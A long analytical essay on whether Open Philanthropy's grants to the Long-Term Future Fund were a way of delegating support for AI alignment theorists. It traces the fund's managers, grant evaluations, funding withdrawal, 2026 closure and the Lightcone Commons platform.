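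Zabel thought the team had plenty of money and too few people to spend it well. It had begun to judge some programmes more by how much good they did per hour of work and less by how much they did per dollar. A regranting fund appeals to such a team because someone else does most of the work of reading applications. This is a good reason to fund the LTFF, but it applies equally whether the LTFF supports a theorist, an experimenter or a student of biosecurity.

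Two passages in the post bear on theoretical research. Zabel observed that good research can draw people into a field, for example when a conceptual insight opens up several narrower questions for others to study. Zabel also described a reluctance to face the pessimism of people at MIRI, who thought that most or all approaches to alignment had little hope of succeeding. Much of their argument made sense to Zabel, who worried about underestimating it because it was frightening. Zabel did not suggest paying someone else to look for unusual theoretical work, though a funder with that worry might well do so. The list of projects on which the team might spend tens of millions more included courses, student groups, books and videos, but no theoretical research.

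When Open Philanthropy had a reason for delegating in an earlier case, it wrote the reason down. In March 2018 it gave CEA $5 million for a fund that Carl Shulman, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, would control. In Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — New Discretionary Fund*, staff explained that Shulman had advised them extensively and might find outstanding grants "that we could not". They wanted to test whether he could spend a first $5 million better than Open Philanthropy could spend its last $5 million. They said he might support work such as economic models of how automating parts of AI development would affect its speed.

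At the same time, Open Philanthropy was testing a scheme in which outside investigators recommended grants but its own decision-makers discussed and approved them. It could have used either method for theory, by giving a trusted theorist a budget or by asking one for recommendations. However, the descriptions of the LTFF grants name no manager whose judgement of theory Open Philanthropy trusted, and they give no examples of theoretical work.

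The absence matters less than it would for a funder that explained every grant at length, because by 2022 Open Philanthropy often published only a few sentences about a grant, as it did for ARC. But the reasons it did give were general, which supports the view that it was delegating small and unfamiliar grants and that theorists benefited incidentally.

### Knowledge

Bergal was already chairing the LTFF when Open Philanthropy made the hire, and Max Daniel was chairing the EAIF before joining Open Philanthropy in November 2022. The overlap therefore looks more like the result of a small field with few experienced grantmakers than an attempt by Open Philanthropy to put its own people in charge.

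Bergal, an Open Philanthropy employee, knew a great deal about the fund's grants. Bergal decided which manager would evaluate each application, and by 2023 also checked most of the decisions. It would have been hard to do this for more than two years without noticing that the fund supported theorists. Bergal's job at Open Philanthropy also involved AI. Bergal's Effective Altruism Forum profile, under the username abergal, describes a week divided equally between AI and community building.

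Bergal also thought well of at least one of the theory grants. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal called a number of the fund's grants "great" and singled out seven recipients: the forecasting platform Manifold Markets, the research podcast AXRP, the video maker Robert Miles, a forecasting tournament on existential risk, the machine-learning professor David Krueger, the MATS training programme and Vanessa Kosoy. Only Kosoy was plainly a theorist. Bergal made this personal judgement in 2023, after Open Philanthropy had awarded the fixed grants, so it could not have influenced them.

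Some of what Bergal learned reached Open Philanthropy. Reading the LTFF's applications gave Bergal a better idea of what people wanted to work on and helped identify opportunities for Open Philanthropy. It also led Bergal to press colleagues there to make grants faster, simplify their procedures and investigate certain areas sooner. Bergal did not name the areas, so it is unclear whether they included theory.

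Bergal tried to keep the two roles apart in public. The LTFF's reports on its grants from late 2021 and from January 2022 to April 2023 both carry a notice above Bergal's section. In it, Bergal speaks only personally and warns that the LTFF's decision to fund or reject someone does not make a grant from Open Philanthropy more or less likely. Bergal's high opinion of Kosoy is therefore not Open Philanthropy's, even though Bergal was helping to give away money for both.

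EA Funds made a similar distinction when it said that Open Philanthropy as an organisation had limited visibility into its activities. This is easy to believe, since the LTFF itself had no good breakdown of its grants by cause. The fund also didn't publish its report on the grants from January 2022 to April 2023 until August 2023, after Open Philanthropy had made all its known fixed grants to the fund. Open Philanthropy staff who wanted to know what share of the money went to theory would have had to ask Bergal or go through the grants one by one.

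They could easily have learned that the share was not zero. In May 2021, before Open Philanthropy's first known gift, the Long-Term Future Fund listed a grant to John Wentworth among its highlights. The grant was to test an empirical claim, Wentworth's hypothesis about natural abstractions, but that hypothesis was one of the main subjects of conceptual alignment research at the time.

Open Philanthropy could have learned from published reports that the LTFF supported conceptual work, its own employee was approving more of that work, and Open Philanthropy renewed its support several times. This is strong evidence against abstention. Telling delegation from incidental support is harder. Delegation requires this kind of knowledge, but the knowledge doesn't establish delegation, because a donor can foresee a result without wanting it.

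### Control

Open Philanthropy attached minimal restrictions to its money, so on paper the LTFF's managers could fund almost any theorist they liked. But Open Philanthropy had unusually many informal opportunities to influence how they spent it. Zabel supervised Bergal and, as a board member of the charity behind EA Funds, regularly advised Caleb Parikh on everyday problems and overall strategy.

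It is less clear that Zabel used them to influence grants. The pressure Parikh described came from the managers themselves, some of whom wanted to defer to Open Philanthropy more than its own grantmaker thought necessary. Parikh gave no examples, so there is no way to tell whether any of this concerned theory.

Open Philanthropy also influenced the standard the LTFF's grants had to meet. In a September 2023 discussion with colleagues, Linchuan Zhang recalled that the LTFF had spent 2021 and 2022 trying to share a minimum standard with other longtermist funders. In practice this meant matching Open Philanthropy's. A common standard sets how good a grant has to be without specifying what kind of work it pays for. But nobody can measure the value of a proof precisely, so a manager who tried to imagine how highly Open Philanthropy would rate a theorist might have been more cautious than one who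 relied on their own opinion.

Zhang did not usually give Open Philanthropy's opinion of a project much weight, but did use it to save time on some checks. The main exception was technical fields in which Open Philanthropy had experience, such as biosecurity, where Zhang might ask its staff for a quick explanation of their decision. A former manager, commenting on Bergal's *Reflections*, remembered the fund relying on Open Philanthropy's view when a person or organisation was hard to evaluate, and relying heavily on personal networks in general. Both accounts suggest that Open Philanthropy had the least influence over decisions about independent theorists. Most of the LTFF's stronger applicants had never applied to Open Philanthropy, so it had no evaluation of them for a manager to use.

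For some theory-related grants, the fund published the name of the person who evaluated them and a reason for the decision. These are the main examples from July 2021 to April 2023:

| Grant | Evaluator | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vanessa Kosoy, learning-theoretic agenda | Oliver Habryka | Positive references and perceptive comments in online discussions |
| Alexander Turner, shard theory and interpretability | Oliver Habryka | Good work that produced more insight than expected |
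| Aysajan Eziz, apprenticeship | Oliver Habryka | More people would work with Wentworth |
| John Wentworth, general research (a private funder paid) | Evan Hubinger | Consistently impressive earlier work |
| Adam Shimi, supplement to an earlier grant | Evan Hubinger | Promising research and a shortage of money |
| PIBBSS fellowship | Evan Hubinger | A strong group of mentors |
| MATS training programme | Asya Bergal at first, then Caleb Parikh | Few other ways for beginners to try alignment research |
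| Retreat for winners of ARC's contest | Asya Bergal | Winners seemed unusually likely to contribute to the field |

Habryka and Hubinger handled the individual researchers, while the grants Bergal evaluated were for training and an event, the two things Bergal's team at Open Philanthropy existed to support. So where the fund named an evaluator, the person judging a theorist usually did not work at Open Philanthropy. But of the ten strictly theoretical grants that the LTFF made between January 2022 and April 2023, only Kosoy's has a write-up that identifies an evaluator.

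Bergal still had some power over the other managers, because a chair can affect an application's chances by choosing who evaluates it. Bergal once explained on the forum that Habryka was probably the manager most sceptical of policy work and had evaluated almost none of it. Theorists' applications seem to have gone to managers who were open to their work. This may have been because Bergal valued theory, or simply because Habryka and Hubinger knew more about alignment than the other managers.

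Habryka was not trying to please Open Philanthropy, and in the September 2023 discussion mentioned having many disagreements with its funding decisions. Habryka's own opinion of a research direction did not settle whether to fund it either. Turner had spent years formalising the idea that many goals would lead an AI system to seek power, and had then moved on to shard theory. Neither subject excited Habryka, but Turner kept producing interesting results in areas Habryka had expected to be fruitless, and Habryka thought the fund should reward work that proved its evaluator partly wrong. Habryka also regretted how formally Turner had presented the power-seeking theorems, because readers took them to show more than they did.

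Habryka had much less evidence for judging Kosoy's work. Habryka had read little of the main research agenda, which is mathematically dense, and had not found anyone who could explain it simply. But several people gave Kosoy good references, and Kosoy's contributions to other online discussions suggested a deep understanding of alignment. Habryka guessed that the research would mostly help by exposing confusions and false assumptions about how intelligent machines will work, so that other researchers could choose between approaches more wisely. Habryka warned against putting much trust in this guess, because Habryka was deferring so heavily to others.

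Open Philanthropy left the decision to the LTFF, the LTFF left most of it to Habryka, and Habryka relied on people who knew the mathematics better. If Open Philanthropy was paying for expert judgement of theory, it got little from the fund's staff in this case. Open Philanthropy had studied this kind of work, including a draft by Kosoy, far more closely in its own 2016 review of MIRI. The LTFF could offer a manager willing to pay for two years of work based on references.

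Relying on references is a reasonable way to fund research that few people understand. Open Philanthropy relied on one outside reviewer when it increased its support for MIRI in 2017. But because the LTFF's managers relied on references, they had no obvious advantage over Open Philanthropy in judging Kosoy's mathematics. Their advantage was that they had an application and were prepared to act on it.

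The managers became more independent in 2023. After the FTX Future Fund closed, both Parikh and Open Philanthropy wanted EA Funds to be visibly separate from Open Philanthropy, whose staff proposed steps towards this early that year. Daniel stepped down from the EAIF on 2 August, and Bergal planned to leave the LTFF in October. Parikh would switch to meeting with a member of the charity's board who did not work at Open Philanthropy. EA Funds also said it was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy again, though it did not firmly commit to this. A commenter on the EA Funds announcement pointed out that the rule would not apply to ordinary fund managers.

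EA Funds hoped its managers would feel less beholden to Open Philanthropy and that people in general would be more willing to disagree with it. It also wanted to pursue work that Open Philanthropy considered less promising than the funds' existing work. Those hopes imply that the managers had not felt fully free before. Parikh told a reader that the funds would not deliberately oppose Open Philanthropy's views, but would make some decisions differently.

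The evidence suggests that the LTFF's managers chose which theorists to support, though Open Philanthropy had some influence on the standard they used. This again counts against abstention, because an abstaining funder with Zabel's access could have asked the fund to stop supporting theorists. The evidence fits delegation and incidental support equally well, because in both cases the funder leaves the choice to someone else.

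### Substitution

Nick Beckstead was well placed to find out whether the LTFF could fund what Open Philanthropy would not, because he was the fund's first manager and worked at Open Philanthropy at the same time. According to a statement in CEA's *EA Funds* (2018), he took on the fund to make grants that he could not make through Open Philanthropy, mainly larger ones to effective altruist organisations and groups working on global catastrophic risks. He found fewer such grants than he expected, partly because Open Philanthropy's own spending in the same areas grew so quickly.

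Beckstead's account does not mention any good theorists whom Open Philanthropy turned away in 2017 and 2018, though he should have been well placed to help them if there had been many. MIRI had just received a three-year grant from Open Philanthropy, so it did not need the LTFF to get around a refusal. At that time, there seems to have been little theory that Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to fund but could not.

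But Beckstead chose not to search for other applicants. He had agreed to manage the fund on the understanding that it would take little extra time, and he thought any spare hours would do more good at Open Philanthropy. He found few suitable grants among the opportunities that came his way, but there may have been others. He was also looking for projects that he liked himself. An Open Philanthropy employee who runs a second fund can get around the employer's rules, but will probably share many of its blind spots.

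CEA came to the same conclusion. It had assumed that managers from GiveWell and Open Philanthropy would easily find grants that their employers were reluctant to make but that were as good as their usual ones. This had not always happened, and CEA now worried that drawing all its managers from those two organisations would narrow the range of views behind funding decisions. Beckstead recommended replacing himself with people who could not make most of their grants by other means. He stepped down after his final grants in July 2018, and CEA planned to try a committee. Less than three years later, the LTFF again had a chair who worked at Open Philanthropy, though this time other managers did most of the evaluating.

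Beckstead's account is also limited because it predates Open Philanthropy's first known gift to the LTFF by more than three years. By then, the fund worked very differently. Bergal had replaced its three annual rounds with a form that anyone could fill in at any time. Bergal believed that this brought in many applicants whom other funders never saw, and that the LTFF was the only funder that would consider any kind of project at any time of year. Applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023.

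Open Philanthropy had no open application form for safety research and not enough staff to read the applications one would attract. Habryka guessed that its community-building team, with seven or eight people, was already making 350 to 450 grants a year. According to Zhang, people had been discussing replacements for the LTFF since early 2022, and one idea was for an organisation such as Open Philanthropy to set up its own branch to do the same work. That idea would make little sense if the LTFF mostly funded projects that Open Philanthropy disapproved of.

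Open Philanthropy also does not seem to have objected to the LTFF's recipients in principle. It supported ARC and MATS directly in 2022, when the LTFF paid for a retreat and for training. Its successor, Coefficient Giving, later backed Kosoy's agenda. Bergal said in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was still funding individual researchers it found by other means, and thought it might support some MATS participants. If the LTFF and Open Philanthropy did apply a similar standard in 2021 and 2022, Open Philanthropy would have found many of the LTFF's grants acceptable, given time to consider them.

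Kosoy's case is more complicated because Zabel's remark was about valuable projects that Open Philanthropy had not encountered, and it had encountered Kosoy's work by 2016, when its reviewers were divided about it. Its 2021 call for proposals had no obvious place for a general theory of agents. The LTFF supported Kosoy anyway, Bergal came to regard this as one of the fund's great grants, and direct support followed. This is roughly what one would hope to see if Open Philanthropy had been using the LTFF to guard against a blind spot.

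But this is only one case, and the order of events may be a coincidence. Nobody at Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving has said publicly that the LTFF's grants changed their view of Kosoy. The LTFF also made its first grant to Kosoy in 2020, before Open Philanthropy was a donor. The people who dealt with the LTFF had not taken part in the review of MIRI, and may not have known that it included Kosoy's draft.

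The LTFF mostly paid for work that Open Philanthropy had no time to find, rather than work it had decided against. For most of the LTFF's theory-related grants, the evidence therefore suggests that Open Philanthropy was delegating small grants in general. General theories of agency are a partial exception, because Open Philanthropy doubted both their usefulness and its own ability to judge them. Delegation of theory is more plausible for the few grants on agency, provided that Open Philanthropy intended it.

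### Small grants and theory

If the LTFF had announced in 2022 that it would stop funding theorists and give their money to independent experimenters, the reasons Zabel gave would have applied just as strongly. The fund would still have made small grants to people Open Philanthropy had not met, and saved Open Philanthropy's staff a great deal of work. Strictly theoretical research received only about 4% of the fund's money, so Open Philanthropy might not have noticed the change.

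Suppose the LTFF had announced that it would make only large grants to established organisations, and had kept funding every theorist through them. Theory would have been as well funded as before, but Open Philanthropy would have had much less reason to support the LTFF, because it could have made those grants itself. The fund might also have lost the 2023 match, which depended on its operating broadly as it had in the past. Open Philanthropy's support seems to have depended on the size and variety of the grants, and hardly at all on whether any of them went to theory.

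The LTFF would also have been an odd choice for a funder that wanted to delegate theory. Bergal had trouble hiring managers, especially for technical alignment, and several who joined, including Hubinger, soon left to concentrate on other work. MIRI was a more natural intermediary, since it employed theorists, could judge others and paid the other half of Kosoy's stipend. Open Philanthropy had also supported MIRI partly because its own low opinion of MIRI's research might be wrong, a reason specific to theory. If Open Philanthropy ever delegated the choice of theorists, it came closer to doing so through MIRI than through the LTFF. *New roles on my team* shows that by October 2023 it was considering bringing that expertise in-house.

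A good reply is that we should expect Open Philanthropy's silence about theory, because a funder that worries about its blind spots cannot list them. If it had said that it was paying the LTFF to find alignment theorists, it would already have known that it was neglecting them. On this view, Open Philanthropy was paying for a range of judgements different from its own, and support for theorists was part of what it hoped to get, even though nobody could have said so in advance.

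The reply persuasively explains why Open Philanthropy wanted other grantmakers to exist, but it applies to everything the LTFF chose to fund. In February 2022 the fund paid for a novel based on the effective altruism community, and four months later for an attempt to legalise prediction markets in the United States. If Open Philanthropy delegated theory just by trusting the managers to make grants it didn't expect, then it also delegated the novel and the lobbying. It is more accurate to say that Open Philanthropy delegated the choice of small grants, and that theorists received some of its money because Habryka, Hubinger and their colleagues thought they deserved it.

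## Checking what happened after regular support ended

If Open Philanthropy funded the LTFF partly to support alignment theory, it should have had some plan for the theorists when it stopped. It could have found another intermediary, funded them directly, or trusted the LTFF's other donors to continue supporting them. Its last known grant for the LTFF to give away dates from December 2023, and the fund closed in August 2026. The years between are a reasonable test of whether Open Philanthropy was delegating, though an imperfect one because its staffing, budget and concerns about reputation were also changing.

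### An exit grant or a push for independence

Open Philanthropy and EA Funds presented the 2023 match as a way to make the LTFF more independent. A commenter on the announcement, who had no inside knowledge, suggested as one possible interpretation that Open Philanthropy was ending its support for a fund that no longer met its standard. It had ended its work on criminal justice reform in a similar way, by spinning it off with one last large grant. According to the commenter, Open Philanthropy had recently raised its bar for longtermist grants so far that about half of its earlier ones would have failed. The commenter thought it might also prefer to choose grants itself, now that Bergal and Daniel would have more time for its own grantmaking.

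The point about the bar is reasonable. The LTFF had raised its own bar at the end of 2022, but only enough to exclude 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. If the two funders had started with similar bars, as the LTFF's managers intended, a fair number of the fund's grants would now have met its bar but not Open Philanthropy's.

However, Open Philanthropy made another operating grant to EA Funds in January 2025, a year after the match ended. A funder that has lost confidence in an intermediary has little reason to keep paying its overheads, so the grant is evidence against the commenter's reading. The evidence is weak, because the money supported all four of EA Funds' funds and Open Philanthropy may have cared more about the other three than about the Long-Term Future Fund.

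By 2025, Open Philanthropy had stopped regranting through EA Funds altogether. That year's merger announcement, *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, says that Open Philanthropy "does not fund EA Funds' grantmaking" and that the merging organizations expected this to continue. The EAIF also lost this funding, and it had relied on Open Philanthropy far more heavily than the LTFF had and had little to do with alignment research, so a wish to avoid theory is an unlikely explanation.

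### Good Ventures narrows its giving

Good Ventures' withdrawal from some areas in 2024 also had no obvious connection with alignment theory. The foundation planned to keep increasing its grants in most existing areas, but wanted fewer strategies, ones that its leaders believed in and had time to follow. Readers trying to work out which areas it was leaving named wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare and research on digital minds. In the same discussion, Moskovitz explained that he was trying to limit the demands on his energy more than on his money. Every area took some of that energy, including the energy to defend it, and he would rather see insect welfare led by someone who felt strongly about it.

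A fund like the LTFF fits badly with that aim. Because Open Philanthropy attached so few conditions to its grants, Good Ventures could have to answer for a novel or a lobbying campaign that nobody there had chosen. Proofs about idealised agents are unlikely to embarrass anyone, but a foundation that leaves the fund to avoid controversial projects stops paying for those proofs too. Nobody at Open Philanthropy gave this concern as a reason for ending its support, which it had begun to wind down a year earlier, but it may help explain why the support did not resume.

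Open Philanthropy said it would set a higher bar for grants that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention. It also said the field's dependence on one funder was a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophes. It encouraged other donors to contribute. Zabel had given much the same reason for the match, so the official explanation was at least consistent.

Good Ventures relaxed its position in October 2025 and was again willing to consider research on digital minds, more AI policy work from the political right, and some research on the long-run future. The update did not mention regranting.

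### What Habryka's statement covered

Later in 2024, Oliver Habryka wrote that the LTFF could not get money from Open Philanthropy. As one of the fund's managers, Habryka was well placed to know, but was not neutral, because Open Philanthropy had also cut its support for Habryka's own organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure. The statement seems to conflict with the operating grant that followed within months, unless Habryka meant only money for the LTFF to give away. EA Funds and CEA also distinguished between grantmaking and operating money in their merger announcement.

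The LTFF was on a long list of people and organisations that Habryka thought Open Philanthropy would no longer fund. Many of the others were theorists. The list included MIRI, ARC, John Wentworth, and Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who are known for work on agent foundations. Habryka believed Open Philanthropy had funded almost everyone on the list in 2022, directly or indirectly.

Habryka thought the problem was not theory but that Open Philanthropy had become unwilling to support anyone who might say something controversial or cause trouble for Moskovitz. The list also contained philosophers, essayists and summer schools. Habryka was confident of the general trend but admitted to speculating about motives. ARC was a special case that had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of a conflict of interest between Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. That would explain why Open Philanthropy's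 page for ARC still showed only the two grants from 2022.

Another participant in the discussion suggested that a blacklist was not needed to explain the absence of particular researchers, because Open Philanthropy had only two people making technical safety grants and did not fund much technical work of any kind. Habryka agreed that this part of its grantmaking had been limited in recent years, but guessed that it still came to about $50 million a year.

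If Habryka was even partly right, some theorists lost Open Philanthropy's direct and indirect support at around the same time. A funder that had used the LTFF to reach such people would presumably have looked for a substitute. Open Philanthropy might have reluctantly let the support end without looking for one if it still valued their research but thought the risk to its reputation had become too great. Even then, it would have ranked theory well below its reputation.

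### Who picked up the theorists

In late 2024, one of the LTFF's managers argued publicly that no other funder was ready to do its job. For many technical safety researchers, the fund was the most obvious place to apply and sometimes the only one. More than two-thirds of the trainees in a typical MATS cohort applied to it for funding. Most of the proposed replacements had failed early or did only part of the LTFF's work. The manager also suggested that the LTFF could fund some of the areas that Good Ventures had just left.

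The manager estimated that the fund needed at least well over $1 million a year to be useful, enough to pay for about ten people. In 2023 the managers had hoped to spend that much every month. A minimum isn't directly comparable to a target, but the fund does seem to have shrunk. The LTFF's reported grants from 2020 to March 2024 add up to about $23.5 million, and its lifetime total was just under $35 million. Even if it had granted all the rest after March 2024, it would have spent only about $400,000 a month, compared with $490,000 during the eleven months that included the match. The true figure must be lower, because the fund granted some of the rest between 2017 and 2019.

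Other donors therefore probably did not replace the money Open Philanthropy had stopped giving. This matters because a delegating funder could sensibly have withdrawn if it expected other donors to replace its money, leaving theorists no worse off.

Open Philanthropy funded some alignment theory directly, through its 2025 call and its support for Vanessa Kosoy's agenda. But the call set a high bar for foundational work on agency, the kind of theory that had depended most on the LTFF. The call also came more than a year after the last regranting award, and nobody at Open Philanthropy described it as a replacement for the fund.

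These events count most against abstention, because a funder that refused to support theory would not advertise for theorists. They also count against delegation of theory, though less strongly, because the replacement was late, partial and apparently unplanned. Incidental support fits them best, but a funder that had simply hired more people would probably have acted in much the same way. By 2025 Open Philanthropy had enough grantmakers to run a large call for proposals, and it might have done so whatever it thought the LTFF was for.

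Open Philanthropy also did little to replace the LTFF as a source of small grants in general, but it did help keep the LTFF running. As long as it paid the overheads, other donors could still fund independent researchers through the LTFF's application form and managers. This is a weaker commitment than paying for the grants, and it fits Open Philanthropy's stated wish for more donors.

### The merger and the closure

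EA Funds and CEA merged because Effective Ventures, the charity that housed them both, was shutting down. EA Funds had only two full-time employees and a turnover of more than $10 million, and the organisations thought EA Funds was more likely to survive inside CEA than alone. They said Open Philanthropy knew about the merger and that they did not expect it to restrict grantmaking as a condition of supporting operations.

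The immediate effect on applicants was a delay. CEA planned to process no new grants in June and July 2025, and warned that applications submitted after 9 May would have to wait until at least August. A theorist whose stipend ran out in June could have gone most of the summer without pay.

EA Funds and CEA wrote in a footnote that they would consider renaming a fund if its staff or methods changed sharply, and that this was most likely to happen to the LTFF. The managers instead closed the fund thirteen months after the target date for the merger.

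Caleb Parikh explained the decision, speaking only for himself about the reasons. Few other funders worked on AI safety when the LTFF started in 2017, but several now made many grants for technical research, policy and career changes. Parikh still trusted the judgement of part-time managers, but making many small grants needed someone's full attention, and the managers had other projects that they thought would do more good.

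The legal work had also become a burden. Some of the grants Parikh was most enthusiastic about went to individuals, companies or projects close to politics, and these took disproportionate time and exposed CEA to risk. Parikh had begun to avoid considering grants that CEA would find difficult. Theorists working alone counted as individuals, although paying someone to do mathematics is presumably easier to defend as charity than most other grants of these kinds.

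Parikh did not mention Open Philanthropy's withdrawal, and the LTFF still had money. The managers decided to distribute up to three-quarters of the balance themselves, mainly through Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, and to give the rest to EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund. Lightcone Commons expected about $2 million from the LTFF, and the Transformative AI Fund reported a seed grant of about $1 million. The LTFF must therefore have had roughly $3 million to $4 million left, three or four times what it had during the shortage of July 2023. Open Philanthropy's departure may have made the LTFF smaller, but does not seem to have forced the fund to close.

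### How Lightcone Commons allocates money

Habryka based Lightcone Commons on a method developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and explained it in the launch announcement, *Lightcone Commons* (2026). Researchers and organisations apply through a short form. Evaluators rank the projects in the order they would fund them and state how much each should get before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Donors rank the evaluators in the same way, or rank projects directly if they have the time. Software works out which grants would follow from these rankings.

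The proportional rule for sharing costs applies only up to the amount that both donors want a project to have. Suppose a theorist asks for $90,000. One donor is giving away $5 million and relies on an evaluator who would pay up to $60,000. Another is giving away $10 million and relies on an evaluator who would pay the full amount. The donors split the first $60,000 one to two, and the second donor pays the remaining $30,000 alone.

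No evaluator or donor can veto a project that someone else wants to fund. This may be the most important rule for unusual research, because a project needs only one enthusiastic evaluator with enough money behind them. Under the LTFF's system of average scores, a sceptical manager could block an application that a colleague strongly supported.

The drawback is that an application also needs at least one evaluator willing to study it. According to *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who evaluated projects in the first round, planned to leave out almost everything beyond a few core interests. He welcomed this freedom after struggling with more than 200 applications in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round. Platform staff read every application when it arrives, but a mathematically dense proposal could still go unranked if nobody on the panel felt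 able to judge it.

Donors can look at the applications, read most of the evaluations and see which grants their money would fund before they commit any of it. In a conversation that Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund published before the launch, Habryka named Moskovitz as the sort of donor who might want this. Someone with a fortune to give away usually has to set up a foundation and trust its staff for years. Habryka wanted to offer donors an option that required much less trust, and complained that Coefficient Giving had largely abandoned the openness that once made it easy for Moskovitz to rely on it.

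### Whether this is a new route to theory

Moskovitz tentatively agreed to put about $5 million into the first round, and $10 million over the first year if the round went well. Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it. The LTFF's $2 million and contributions from several smaller donors brought the planned total to about $24 million, with roughly a fifth coming from Moskovitz.

This was a change from two years earlier. In the 2024 discussion of Good Ventures' withdrawal, Habryka had complained that Open Philanthropy declined to fund Lightspeed Grants, a predecessor of the platform, and discouraged work on it. Moskovitz replied that he too wanted the field to have more independent donors, and that he regretted any part Open Philanthropy had played in preventing that.

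Several of the evaluators had backed theory before or were likely to be sympathetic to it. Habryka and Parikh were both evaluators, so the person who had recommended the LTFF's grants to Kosoy and Alexander Turner could now recommend how to spend some of Moskovitz's money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, were evaluators too. If the evaluators gave strictly theoretical research the same 4 or 5% share that the LTFF had, theorists would get $200,000 to $250,000 of Moskovitz's $5 million. That is more than half of the low estimate of the total Open Philanthropy gave theorists through the LTFF between January 2022 and March 2024.

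Some donors have come to the platform with their own theoretical interests. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) describes a plan to use it for very small grants from the Corrigibility Research Fund. An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and the fund's largest prize that September, $14,000, went to research on constructing goals that accept such changes. The platform's rule for sharing costs could let a small fund support projects that cost far more than it contributes. If a donor with $100,000 and a donor with $5 million both wanted to fund a $51,000 project, the small donor would pay $1,000 and the large one $50,000.

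But the named participant is Moskovitz, not Coefficient Giving. He may have joined because he wanted advice from people outside the organisation that usually advises him. If so, his participation reveals little about how its staff regard theory. It also cannot show what Open Philanthropy intended when it funded the LTFF several years earlier.

Moskovitz's giving on Lightcone Commons could reveal more about his intentions than the LTFF grants did about Open Philanthropy's. A donor to the LTFF gave first and could read about the grants a year later, if at all. On Lightcone Commons, Moskovitz could see before giving that following Soares, for example, would send money to a particular theorist. If he went ahead, he would have knowingly accepted the theorist's share, though perhaps without wanting it for its own sake.

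Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants by mid-November 2026. Donors could change their budgets or leave until the end, so the planned contributions do not reliably show who paid for the grants. To establish Moskovitz's motives, one would need to know which evaluators he followed and why he chose them, not just which recipients were funded.

The money may also be less dependable than the number of donors suggests. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz had both invested heavily in AI. If so, a crash in the value of AI companies could reduce the platform's two largest named contributions at once.

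Lightcone Commons inherited some of the LTFF's managers, while the Transformative AI Fund has a full-time team and, like the LTFF, accepts applications from anyone at any time, including individuals. Technical research is one of its main subjects. Its grants are usually between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which is enough for a theorist's salary. But EA Funds created it mostly to help new organisations get started, because it believed the field would soon have more money than places to spend it, and funding a person who works alone on proofs does little to solve that problem.

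Coefficient Giving may be helping to pay the new fund's staff, since EA Funds expected it to keep supporting operations through CEA. It is not known to have given the fund any money to regrant. EA Funds expected to publish the new fund's first quarterly report before the end of 2026, with spending broken down by cause area, which could group theorists with experimenters.
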